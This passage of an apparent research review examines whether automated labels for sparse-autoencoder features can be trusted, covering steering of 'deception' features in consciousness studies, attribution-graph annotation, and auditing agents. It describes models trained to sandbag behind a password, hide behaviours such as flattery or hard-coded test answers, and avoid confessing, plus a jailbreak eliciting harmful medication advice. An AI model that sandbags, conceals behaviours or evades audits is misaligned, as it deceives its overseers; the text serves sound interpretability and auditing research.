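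Alternatively, the features may affect what the model learned in training about how to talk about itself. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) reports that, in three small Llama and Gemma models, removing a direction linked to safety training significantly changed how far the models attributed a mind to themselves. Their accuracy on benchmarks did not change. The same intervention also changed their answers about other minds, the supernatural and God. An intervention can therefore alter claims of consciousness without acting on deception.

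Berg and colleagues' check on violent and toxic content would not detect a mechanism that affected only how the model describes itself. A better check would be to ask the steered Llama whether dogs, rivers and thermostats have minds. If suppressing the features also made it more likely to say yes, a change in how the model attributes minds would explain the result better than a change in honesty.

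Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where denials of consciousness come from in two families of open models. The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later in training. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, the models behaved much more like untuned ones. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so they may be a poor guide to Llama 3.3 70B. Still, if a denial is a learned script that depends on the assistant's role, then steering features connected with playing a role could strengthen or weaken the script without making the model more or less honest.

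Some of the amplified replies suggest a simpler reading, that the features may promote language about pretence. One reply described Llama as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another described its own words as a fabrication. If the features do promote such language, adding them would produce denials that mention illusions and fabrications. Treating those denials as deceptive would again confuse the topic of deception with deceptive conduct, this time in the model's output.

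Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, studied models' claims about their own sentience without steering. They trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it takes the answer to a question to be yes, even when it is instructed to say otherwise. Their most reliable classifier flagged denials that were probably untruthful, such as a model's claim not to know how jailbreak prompts work, but did not flag the models' denials of being sentient.

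They also tried a self-referential prompt similar to the original. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's average probability of answering yes across 51 questions about sentience.

| The question is about | Ordinary prompt | Self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Language models in general | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| The model itself | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The prompt raised the model's claims about itself, as Berg and colleagues would predict, but the classifier's estimate for the same questions barely moved, from 0.20 to 0.22. The prompt also made the model much less sure that humans are sentient, and all three averages moved towards 0.5, so part of the rise may reflect a general loss of confidence. Kaiser and Enderby attribute most of the rise to a few questions that the models began to affirm, such as whether they can attend to their own mental states. However, the standard deviation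 of Llama's answers about itself also fell, from 0.31 to 0.17, which is hard to explain by a few questions alone.

To reconcile the studies, Kaiser and Enderby suggest that steering the deception and roleplay features may make the model believe it is sentient, rather than stop it from lying about it. They propose running their classifiers during steering, and a commenter in the forum discussion *Claude and performative uncertainty* proposes much the same. If suppressing the features changed both the classifier's estimate and the model's answer, the features would be altering a belief, and "deception" would be a poor label. If the estimate was already high and only the answer changed, that would support the label.

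### An emoticon feature that raised test scores

A smaller experiment on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) in Llama 3.3 70B did include features unrelated to the behaviour. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Llama answered 58.6% correctly under an ordinary prompt and 15.6% under a prompt that made it underperform.

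They chose 15 features by hand from Goodfire's labels, including one called "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which is close to a definition of sandbagging. They steered each at ±0.5 and ±1 while the model was underperforming and calculated how much of the lost accuracy came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

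Some of the features with labels about sandbagging or being evaluated recovered more accuracy than the unrelated ones, which gives those labels some support. But amplifying a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, and the researchers could not explain why. Features labelled as being about accuracy or achieving the best performance had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected them to help.

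The measure makes it easy for an unrelated feature to look useful. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. A score of 15.6% is possible only because the model often recognises the right answer and avoids it. Steering that left the model guessing at random would count as a 22% recovery, since (25 − 15.6) / 43 is about 0.22. The measure also ignored refusals and gibberish. The researchers acknowledge that the features may have been adding noise instead of acting on sandbagging.

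Without the emoticon feature, a reader might have taken any recovery from the sandbagging feature as proof that its label was right. The experiment shows that little can be concluded from one well-named feature that works, though it cannot show that the label is wrong. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model it was no longer in a test also worked, with no feature involved.

### Naming a feature after its effect

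Researchers can avoid relying on an automated label by steering first and naming the feature after the effect, though the name then depends on how they classify that effect. Lim and colleagues built their list of 112 deception features in Qwen3-4B this way. When the model revealed the secret string, they increased a feature to six times its original strength. When the model kept the secret, they set the feature to minus four times its original strength. If either change reversed the outcome, they added the feature to the list.

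Any reply that did not reveal the string counted as deceptive, so a feature that turned the reply into nonsense at six times its strength would have counted as a deception feature. A change from not revealing the string to revealing it is better evidence, because a model has to be fairly coherent to print a random string correctly. Listing the two kinds of feature separately would show how many of the 112 depend on the weaker evidence.

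The deception case in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has a different difficulty, because two features with different labels had the same effect. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget something, the model claimed to have done so, though its architecture makes this impossible. Anthropic's researchers looked at the features active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Holding that feature at a high value made the model answer accurately, and so did steering with another feature, which they read as openness and honesty.

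Either experiment alone would suggest an explanation for why the model corrects itself, either that it notices a conflict or that it becomes more honest. Since steering either feature corrects the answer, the correction is not enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether both features act through something else. Steering can replace a false answer with a true one whether or not either label is accurate.

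Comparing the chosen features with random ones can show that the chosen features matter, but not that their labels are correct. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes steering intended to improve a model's judgement about when to decline a question it cannot answer. Changing one feature had no effect. Switching off 200 selected features, 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than switching off random sets of the same size. But, as the title indicates, this pushed the model towards making things up, which looked like better calibration.

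*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), a study begun at AE Studio, includes another useful comparison. Its researchers steered features while a model filled in a personality questionnaire, and in a separate condition they prompted the model to be deeply Machiavellian. The prompted condition shows how the model answers when openly told to display the trait. Berg and colleagues could have made a similar comparison by telling Llama to be deceptive and then asking whether it was conscious. If the instruction and the amplified features had different effects, that would be a reason to doubt the label.

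### How the label became a fact

People worded the consciousness result more strongly as they repeated it, although nobody tested the labels in the meantime. The change began in the original paper. The methods section refers to "deception- and roleplay-related" features, and at least two of the six examples are about roleplay. The abstract shortens this to "deception features", and the discussion mentions circuits that govern honesty, although Berg and colleagues steered features at one point in the model and did not trace a circuit. Their limitations section covers the effects of training and the possibility of imitation, but not the accuracy of the labels.

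AE Studio's summary page describes the experiment as steering "deception- and roleplay-related circuits". Press coverage then treated the label as a description of what the features do. The Decoder's *New research finds LLMs report subjective experience most when roleplay is reduced* says that adjusting the features raises or lowers the model's tendency to roleplay or deceive. It also reports that "models" claimed experience 96% of the time, although the steering involved only Llama. The original paper uses the same plural, however, and the article makes clear that the result does not prove machine consciousness.

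*The state of AI consciousness research*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers the study under a heading about self-reports that strengthen "when deception is suppressed". By April 2026, the blog post *The Deception Gate* was describing the features as "responsible for deception and role-playing", with a subtitle about removing an AI's ability to lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues had already turned one of the same features down as far as it would go, and the model still lied.

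Researchers have been more careful, though they also repeat the labels. Kaiser and Enderby write of features "associated with" deception or roleplay and question what steering them does. Šekrst cites the study as finding that features for deception and roleplay gate the model's self-reports, and does not question the labels. Šekrst argues that a model's trained denials and affirmations are not evidence about its inner life.

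Nobody has shown that these labels are wrong. If someone did, The Decoder's explanation of the result and the premise of *The Deception Gate* would have to change, because both depend on the features controlling deception. Šekrst's main conclusion would still hold, since it is based on counts of training text and tests of other models. Kaiser and Enderby's classifier results would also hold, and their apparent conflict with the steering study would largely disappear.

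## Automated labels in the annotation of attribution graphs

An attribution graph needs a separate label for each step of a computation, and the explanation depends on how those labels fit together. Interpreting a steering experiment usually depends on just one label or a few similar ones.

The standard example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which many models complete with "Austin". Researchers who have traced this computation conclude that the model first identifies the state as Texas and then recalls its capital. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the evidence for the first step is a set of active features that someone has labeled "Texas".

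### From a prompt to a named circuit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method at Anthropic, using transcoders to replace a model's MLPs. For a given prompt, an attribution graph connects the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes represent what the transcoders fail to reproduce. Each connection's weight is computed with the same kind of product that Dunefsky and colleagues used.

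Software then calculates how much each node contributes to the answer along every path. It ignores the signs of the weights, rescales the connections into each node so that they add up to 1, and sums the paths of all lengths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The matrix A holds the rescaled connections, A² covers paths with two connections, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a Texas feature gets half its input from the token "Dallas", and the output "Austin" gets 40% of its input from this feature and 10% directly from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.

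The software then prunes the graph, keeping just enough of the most influential nodes to account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. For one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236.

Labels first matter when a person starts to read the graph, often with the open-source tool that *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes. The user clicks on a node, looks at the texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes, and writes a name. The user also groups nodes that seem to do the same job into a supernode and names the supernode. Hanna and colleagues annotated the Dallas prompt by hand for Gemma 2 2B, and the graph they shared has five supernodes containing 19 features.

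| Supernode | Features | Token at which they are active |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The last step is an intervention. Hanna and colleagues made a matching graph for Oakland and found features for California. On a reworded Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

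### Where a label can mislead an annotator

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. The larger graphs in the study have about 585 features, so two hours would allow about 12 seconds for each, and nobody reads them all. In 15 hand-annotated graphs, annotators put an average of 34 features per graph into supernodes.

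The label shown on Neuronpedia probably affects which features an annotator opens. If a label makes a feature seem irrelevant, the annotator may never open it, and the finished diagram will then be missing a step with no sign of the omission. This is harder to detect than a wrong name in the diagram, which anyone who checks the feature can see.

A label can also affect how an annotator reads the examples. Someone who has just seen the label "Texas" will notice the texts about Houston and may dismiss a few about Oklahoma as noise. Suppose the six features in the Texas supernode respond to the southern United States in general. Suppressing them would still make "Austin" less likely, but that would no longer show that the model identifies the state before naming its capital. The model might have narrowed the answer to a region and then picked Austin because of a direct association with Dallas.

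The swap with California doesn't settle whether the "Texas" label is correct, because amplifying the California features might produce "Sacramento" whatever the Texas features represent. The swap is better evidence for the "California" label. A more direct check of the "Texas" label would be whether the features are active for Houston and inactive for Tulsa.

A circuit story also needs several names to be right at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a system that describes attribution graphs automatically, use a hand-made Dallas circuit with eight supernodes: Dallas, Texas, capital, state, location, say Austin, say a capital and say a location. If each name is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is

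$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

When one model has written all the labels, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If a graph has eight names and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average is 0.8 wrong names per graph, however the errors are distributed. But 90% of graphs would be entirely right if wrong names always occurred together, and only 20% would be if no graph ever had more than one. Some wrong names would do no harm. The claim that the model under study goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin needs only three of the eight names, and with independent errors all three are right 73% of the time.

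The 90% is only an illustration. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 4% of labels were plainly false, and at that rate all eight would be right 72% of the time. At the 38% failure rate they found under a stricter standard, all eight would be right only 2% of the time. Both error rates are for single features. A supernode's name should be right more often, because it draws on several features and an annotator can correct it.

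### Labels of the form "say X"

Ameisen and colleagues label a feature "say X" when it promotes a particular next token or type of token. Neuronpedia's older labelling method usually missed such features, and Lin designed the newer method partly to catch them. Lin also wanted labels short enough to fit in a graph. The older method described one feature in 23 words, some of them inaccurate, while the newer method labels it "sounds". Lin expected the newer method to be worse at patterns that extend over longer texts, but had not found an example of this by June 2025.

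A "say" label implies that a feature causes the model to produce a particular output, but the evidence for this can be weaker than the wording suggests. For the feature labelled "say 8", the evidence is that an 8 follows the feature's peak activation in the example texts. However, the tokens that the feature directly promotes are unrelated to 8. The feature may still help produce an 8 through later layers, or it may only detect contexts in which an 8 is coming. Steering the feature would help distinguish between these possibilities.

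Anthropic's researchers made a mistake of this kind when labelling features by hand in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, such as 36 and 59. One feature activated before numbers ending in 5, and they labelled it as representing sums that end in 5. It actually responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 17 + 28, whose sum also ends in 5.

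They could find the mistake because addition has a limited set of inputs. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and charted where each feature was active. The difference matters for the circuit because a feature that reads directly from the two numbers cannot represent their sum. Before its threshold, its input f is a contribution from one number plus a contribution from the other, so

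$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs an intermediate step, which features such as the one for 6 and 9 provide. With the wrong label, the explanation would have omitted that step.

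Ameisen and colleagues report "numerous mistakes" of this sort on addition problems and expect worse in areas such as refusals, where nobody can chart every input. A "say" label can also be too broad. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so each "say during" feature applies only in some contexts.

### How often annotators reject a label

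No published study appears to have measured how often annotators override the automated label they see. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels and generally found human ones more reliable, but they don't report how often they overrode the automated ones.

The Dallas graph contains one possible example. Its supernode "capital cities / say a capital city" includes feature 5943 at layer 21. Hanna and colleagues describe using 2.5 million features for this prompt, but every feature number in the shared graph is below 16,384, which suggests that the graph was made with the smaller Gemma transcoders. If so, this is the feature that Neuronpedia now labels "cities". The annotators' name is narrower, but the tokens that the feature promotes most do not show which name is better, because they include Sydney and Toronto, which are capitals only of a state and a province. It is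 unclear whether the annotators had seen the automated label.

Neuronpedia displays automated labels and the local version of circuit-tracer does not, so researchers could fairly easily have two groups annotate the same graph, one with each tool, and compare the names they choose. They could also use existing graphs, because the web address of a saved graph contains its supernodes, their names and the numbers of the features in them. Comparing these names with the labels on the site at the time would give a rough estimate of how often annotators override the labels.

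### Grouping features by their descriptions

In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 mini replaces the human annotator. It writes a new description of each feature in a Gemma 2 2B graph, based on five activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. It then proposes supernodes from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the other features in batches, and finally renames, merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

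Under the instructions, GPT-5 mini should include a name or place in the description if it recurs in the activating texts, "even in a minority of them". A feature for southern states could therefore be labelled a Texas feature because two of five texts mention Texas. On a prompt about the season after spring, human annotators had labelled one group of features "seasons / words relating to specific times of year", and the pipeline labelled it "say summer". Patel and colleagues count this as an improvement because the new label names the intermediate concept, but it is an improvement only if the features do not respond equally to winter.

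GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, with instructions to drop groups that have no clear connection to the reasoning and to rename groups that reflect an irrelevant sense of a word. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph activates on "capital" in financial texts, and a group like this would be renamed something like "capital (general)". The new name makes the graph easier to read, but it hides the fact that the feature does not fit the expected explanation well.

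Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline with people on the 15 hand-annotated graphs. They had a model describe each supernode and scored the description in two ways. In feature detection, a judge model sees ten feature descriptions and has to pick the one that belongs to the supernode. In text detection, it sees ten texts and has to pick the five that activate features in the supernode.

| Who or what made the groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped |
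|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | not given |

The pipeline's advantage is almost entirely in feature detection, which is circular. GPT-5 mini writes the feature descriptions, groups the features by those descriptions, and summarises the same descriptions to describe each group. The judge then matches the summary to one of the descriptions. If someone shuffled the descriptions among the features before grouping, the pipeline would produce much the same groups of descriptions and its feature detection score would hardly change, although most groups would contain the wrong features.

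Shuffling would lower the text detection score, because that test uses the texts that actually activate the features. On this fairer test, people and the pipeline score about the same. But the test is easy, because the wrong answers come from features left out of every group, many of which the pipeline had set aside as grammatical or irrelevant. The judge therefore has to tell Texas from punctuation more often than Texas from Oklahoma. Patel and colleagues repeated both tests with judges from Google and Anthropic and got similar results, which rules out a quirk of one judge but doesn't affect the circularity.

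Feature groups made by people may also score lower because of good decisions. In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature into the Michael Jordan supernode even though it activates more strongly on the word "synergy", because it was responding to the name on that prompt. A judge that saw only a description of the feature would probably reject the placement.

### The middle step in 97 of 100 prompts

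Patel and colleagues then wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with another country. For 97 of them, the pipeline produced a supernode for the right state or country. Of the other three graphs, two contained suitable features that the pipeline had failed to group, and one contained none.

A success meant the supernode's name matched the expected word, apart from a few corrections by hand. GPT-5 mini can state that Dallas is in Texas, and it was given the prompt, so it could have produced the name without using the features. Its instructions forbid this, but Patel and colleagues do not report checking whether it followed them. They could test this by giving it the Dallas prompt with features from an unrelated graph and seeing whether it still outputs "Texas".

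They partly answer the objection with a patching experiment. When they switched off the features in each of these supernodes, the correct capital became less likely. Doubling the features' activations made it more likely, both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. The experiment identifies features by index number, so the supernodes' names don't affect the result. If GPT-5 mini had invented a supernode from the prompt and filled it with irrelevant features, patching those features should not have this effect.

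The experiment is less informative about whether a label is too narrow, because features for southern states would also support "Austin" and the reported results cover only the correct answer. A better test would be to double the supposed Texas features and check whether this also promotes "Atlanta" or "Oklahoma City". Ameisen and colleagues caution that in such experiments, when attention is frozen, the graph and the intervention calculate direct effects from the same weights. The two are therefore almost certain to agree on direct effects, and only the indirect effects are a real test.

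### Good scores without an explanation

Description-based scores are a poor measure of how well labels capture a mechanism, as results on addition show. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and had a model classify the names of the 1,885 supernodes the pipeline produced. Of the names, 65% referred to tokens in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% to saying a number. Only 12, fewer than 1%, described a step in arithmetic. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, the feature detection score was 87%, well above the score for human supernodes on the earlier prompts.

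Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it explains anything. One weakness of their comparison is that Ameisen and colleagues found the steps of addition in two Anthropic models, while Patel and colleagues looked for them in Gemma, whose transcoders may not separate the steps as cleanly. But a pipeline that describes features from ordinary text would have trouble finding the steps anyway, since Anthropic's researchers misinterpreted the feature for 6 and 9 by relying on such text.

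### From 1,000 graphs to two stories

Cheap annotation lets researchers search for circuits that nobody expected. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, which at 5 cents each would cost about $50. GPT-5.4 then rated every graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including hidden intermediate concepts and unexpected mechanisms. Its input was the passage, the predicted word, the names of the supernodes and some feature descriptions. People reviewed ten graphs selected using these ratings and found two of them interesting.

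This kind of search tends to select mistakes. The judge gives a high rating when a concept appears in neither the passage nor the answer, and a wrong label often introduces such a concept. Suppose, for illustration, that each graph had eight labels and each label had a 90% chance of being right. About 570 of the 1,000 graphs would then contain a wrong label. Even if only one in twenty of those graphs appeared to show a hidden concept, the search would produce about 28 false candidates for a shortlist of ten. Patel and colleagues do not explain why they set aside the other eight graphs, but the human review is clearly essential.

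One of the two stories concerns the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Many active features relate to rivers, although the passage does not mention water. Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", and Patel and colleagues suggest that the model had been planning ahead.

"North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features may simply be helping the model choose "Fork" without preparing for "River". To test for planning, one could force the model to write "Fork", suppress the river features, and see whether "River" still follows. If the features respond to travel writing in general, there would be no hidden concept to explain. Patel and colleagues present the case as a proof of concept and do not report an intervention on it.

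The other story is about a film that "won the Academy Award for Best". Gemma's most likely next words are different award categories, and the graph has a supernode for each. Patel and colleagues read this as several continuations competing in parallel. That reading is probably right but not very surprising, because circuit-tracer by default traces back from up to ten likely next words. When several words are likely, we would expect the graph to include features that promote each one.

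### Names based on fresh evidence

Two other approaches collect new evidence about what features do on the prompts under study, so they depend less on stored labels.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) runs each feature on a handful of related prompts, for example with California in place of Texas. Fixed rules then classify the feature by where it peaks. If it peaks consistently on a content word such as "Texas", it is named after that word. If it peaks on words like "is", just before the content word, and sits in layer 7 or later, it is classified as a "say" feature. One feature in the Dallas graph had the stored label "AssemblyCulture", the name of a setting in Microsoft's .NET software. Probe prompting renamed it "(texas) related", and the text that activates it most is a Texas government document. An annotator who relied on the stored label would almost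 certainly have skipped this feature.

The new name can only be a word that occurs in the probes, so a feature for state governments in general might activate most strongly on "Texas" and get that name. Birardi also acknowledges that the code looks in the wrong direction after the word "of", which could affect some "say" names. When Birardi replaced Dallas with Oakland, 25 of 39 features carried over, mostly from early layers, while the Texas features were inactive. This rules out that the Texas features represent US states in general, but they could still represent the South, since Oakland is outside it too.

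The first version of the method used no interventions. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo then ran 45,596 interventions, swapping one entity for another in four factual domains. They report that the labelled supernodes steered the model as predicted in every domain. This supports the labels much more strongly than a detection score does, but a result for whole domains doesn't show what share of the individual labels are wrong.

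Arora and colleagues work with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of transcoder features. Descriptions based on example texts seem to suit neurons less well. When Patel and colleagues tried their pipeline on Gemma's neurons, it grouped only 22% of them, compared with 60% of transcoder features. ADAG replaces the example texts with two measurements for each neuron:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

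Here m is the neuron's activity, x_i is the i-th token of the prompt, and y_j is the model's score for a possible next token j. The input measurement estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the output measurement estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each possible next token. ADAG clusters neurons that are similar on both measurements, and language models then describe the clusters.

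On the eight hand-made supernodes, a model's descriptions predicted the input measurements about as well as an expert's did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The model's descriptions predicted the output measurements better than the expert's, at 0.81 against 0.65. But each of the model's results is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

Interventions on the Dallas prompt support the name "Dallas Texas" for one cluster. When Arora and colleagues switched the cluster off, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and the main alternatives were Oklahoma at 22.1% and Atlanta at 11.8%. The most likely answers were still in the right part of the country, so the cluster seems to supply the information that distinguishes Texas from its neighbours. This result is better evidence against the wider reading than the swap with California.

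A model condenses the longer descriptions into short names, and the same cluster number can have different names in different tables. Cluster 0 is called "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another, and cluster 13 is called both "Oklahoma Tulsa" and "Ohio Oklahoma".

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful advice about taking pills. Without steering, 28% of the responses were harmful. They then switched off or doubled each cluster and collected 50 responses each time.

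| Name of the cluster | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

Removing the "pills safety redirect" cluster made harmful advice much more common, as its label would predict. Removing the "medication safety deflection" cluster stopped the harmful advice, which is the opposite of what its label would predict. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" cluster doubled the rate of harmful advice, although the label implies that the model should have become safer. The paper's text calls the "urgent medication reminders" cluster "medical pronouns" and suggests that it is related to following instructions in general.

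Across variants of the prompt, harmful advice was less common when the "medication safety deflection" cluster contributed more, which agrees with its name; only the steering results contradict it. Arora and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch for either of the two clusters where it occurs, although the table that lists the names also contains the steering results that should have led them to rename the clusters.

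## Agents and auditors that treat feature descriptions as evidence

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and chooses its own next step. It often receives only a feature's label, whereas a person annotating an attribution graph can also read the feature's example texts. Researchers now use agents to look for hidden behaviour in other models, so a wrong label can influence an audit even if no human has read that label.

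### Where a wrong label enters the loop

The agent picks some text and uses a tool to find which features the text activates in the target, the model under investigation. The tool runs the target on the text, passes its activations through an SAE, ranks the features by strength and looks up their labels in a library. The agent receives a list of short phrases and forms a hypothesis from them. It may investigate the hypothesis further before writing its report.

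A label error reaches the agent when it looks up a feature's description. The agent sees only the description and can't recognize a wrong one from its wording. Whether the agent can discover the mistake depends on what it can do besides look up descriptions.

| What the agent can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the labels with a transcript | Whether the labels seem to fit the text |
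| Question the target | Whether the target behaves as the agent suspects |
| Run its own texts through the SAE | Whether the label fits what activates the feature |
| Steer the feature | Whether the label fits what the feature does |

Questioning the target gives only partial protection. If a feature about politeness has the label "flattery", the agent can show the target a bad poem and see whether it flatters. But if the feature that tracks flattery has the label "positive adjectives", the agent may never think to run that test.

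### An audit of 56 models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools help an agent of this kind. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or hard-coding the answers to programming tests. For each behaviour, they trained one version on example conversations and another on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained one copy of each version not to confess using a weaker method, and another copy using a stronger one, which gave 56 models.

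The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten predictions, and a run succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

For the SAE tool, they ran 50 general prompts through the target model and used Goodfire's SAE to record the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. It presumably judged this from the feature labels, in which case the filter favours labels that agree with one another, whether or not they are right.

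| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write many varied prompts and return all the target's responses, without using the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. Five tools that do use the internals, including SAEs, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and were less strongly trained against confessing. On targets more strongly trained against confessing, the same tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat alone.

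Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one case in which SAEs helped. Some targets were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On an easy version of this target, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool returned labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. Because several labels were about the same subject, the agent did not need every one to be right. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers picked this example from many combinations of target and tool. With three other tools, the agent found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

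The scoring also leaves out false positives, the mistakes that matter most here. An agent loses no points for nine wrong predictions if the tenth is right, and every target model has a hidden behavior, so the results would never show a false label leading an agent to report one in a model that has none. A false label could lower the score only by wasting the agent's time.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

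Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative output when tested alone but did not help the agent. They offer three explanations for this gap.

Agents often did not use the tools well. They never called the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs where they had to write their own prompts for it.

Some tools also distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that only had chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and agents investigated these confessions. A list of SAE labels could distract an agent in the same way, because the list is long and some labels will be wrong.

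The third explanation is that agents struggled to infer the right hypothesis from the evidence. When the target hard-coded test answers, one of the active features was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the hard-coding. The label may well be accurate, but it describes the topic of the conversation, while the agents were looking for a behaviour. Features about deception likewise differ from features active during a lie.

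None of the three explanations involves false labels, and the study did not test whether any labels were false. Rerunning the SAE tool with the labels shuffled among the features would show how much the agent gains from correct labels. We expect that most of the extra successes on the regulation target would disappear.

### Suggestive labels in a sandbagging audit

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team trained five models, two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to find those two and could wrongly accuse the other three. It classified one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it was allowed to train the models.

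The blue team did not use SAEs. After the game, when Taylor and colleagues already knew which models were sandbagging, they examined whether SAEs would have helped. Goodfire's SAE was compatible only with the two sandbagging models Cedar and Oak, because the red team had made both from Llama 3.3 70B. The original Llama served as the benign comparison. Cedar underperformed on several tests, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, where it scored 28% without the password and 41% with it.

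The researchers listed the ten strongest features for each model on the test transcripts and marked those with labels about errors, hedging or refusal as potentially suspicious. The table gives each feature's total activation, with its rank in brackets.

| Feature | Goodfire's label | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57634 | The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request | 320.7 (1st) | not in top ten | 143.5 (2nd) |
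| 54533 | The assistant is explaining a programming error and its solution | 65.6 (5th) | 738.0 (1st) | 168.8 (1st) |
| 4028 | Careful explanatory language with appropriate hedging | not in top ten | 235.9 (4th) | 86.8 (4th) |
| 49939 | The assistant should reject the user's request | not in top ten | not in top ten | 80.4 (5th) |

Feature 57634 most clearly shows the risk of treating labels as evidence. It was the strongest feature in the benign model, which never explicitly refused anything in these tests. It was not among Llama's top 20 features on a control set of 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, so it seemed to respond specifically to being tested. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the blue team might have taken this as evidence of sandbagging. The label appears in the top ten for the one benign model but for only one of the two sandbaggers, so if anything it suggests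 that a model is not sandbagging, though three models are far too few to estimate a rate.

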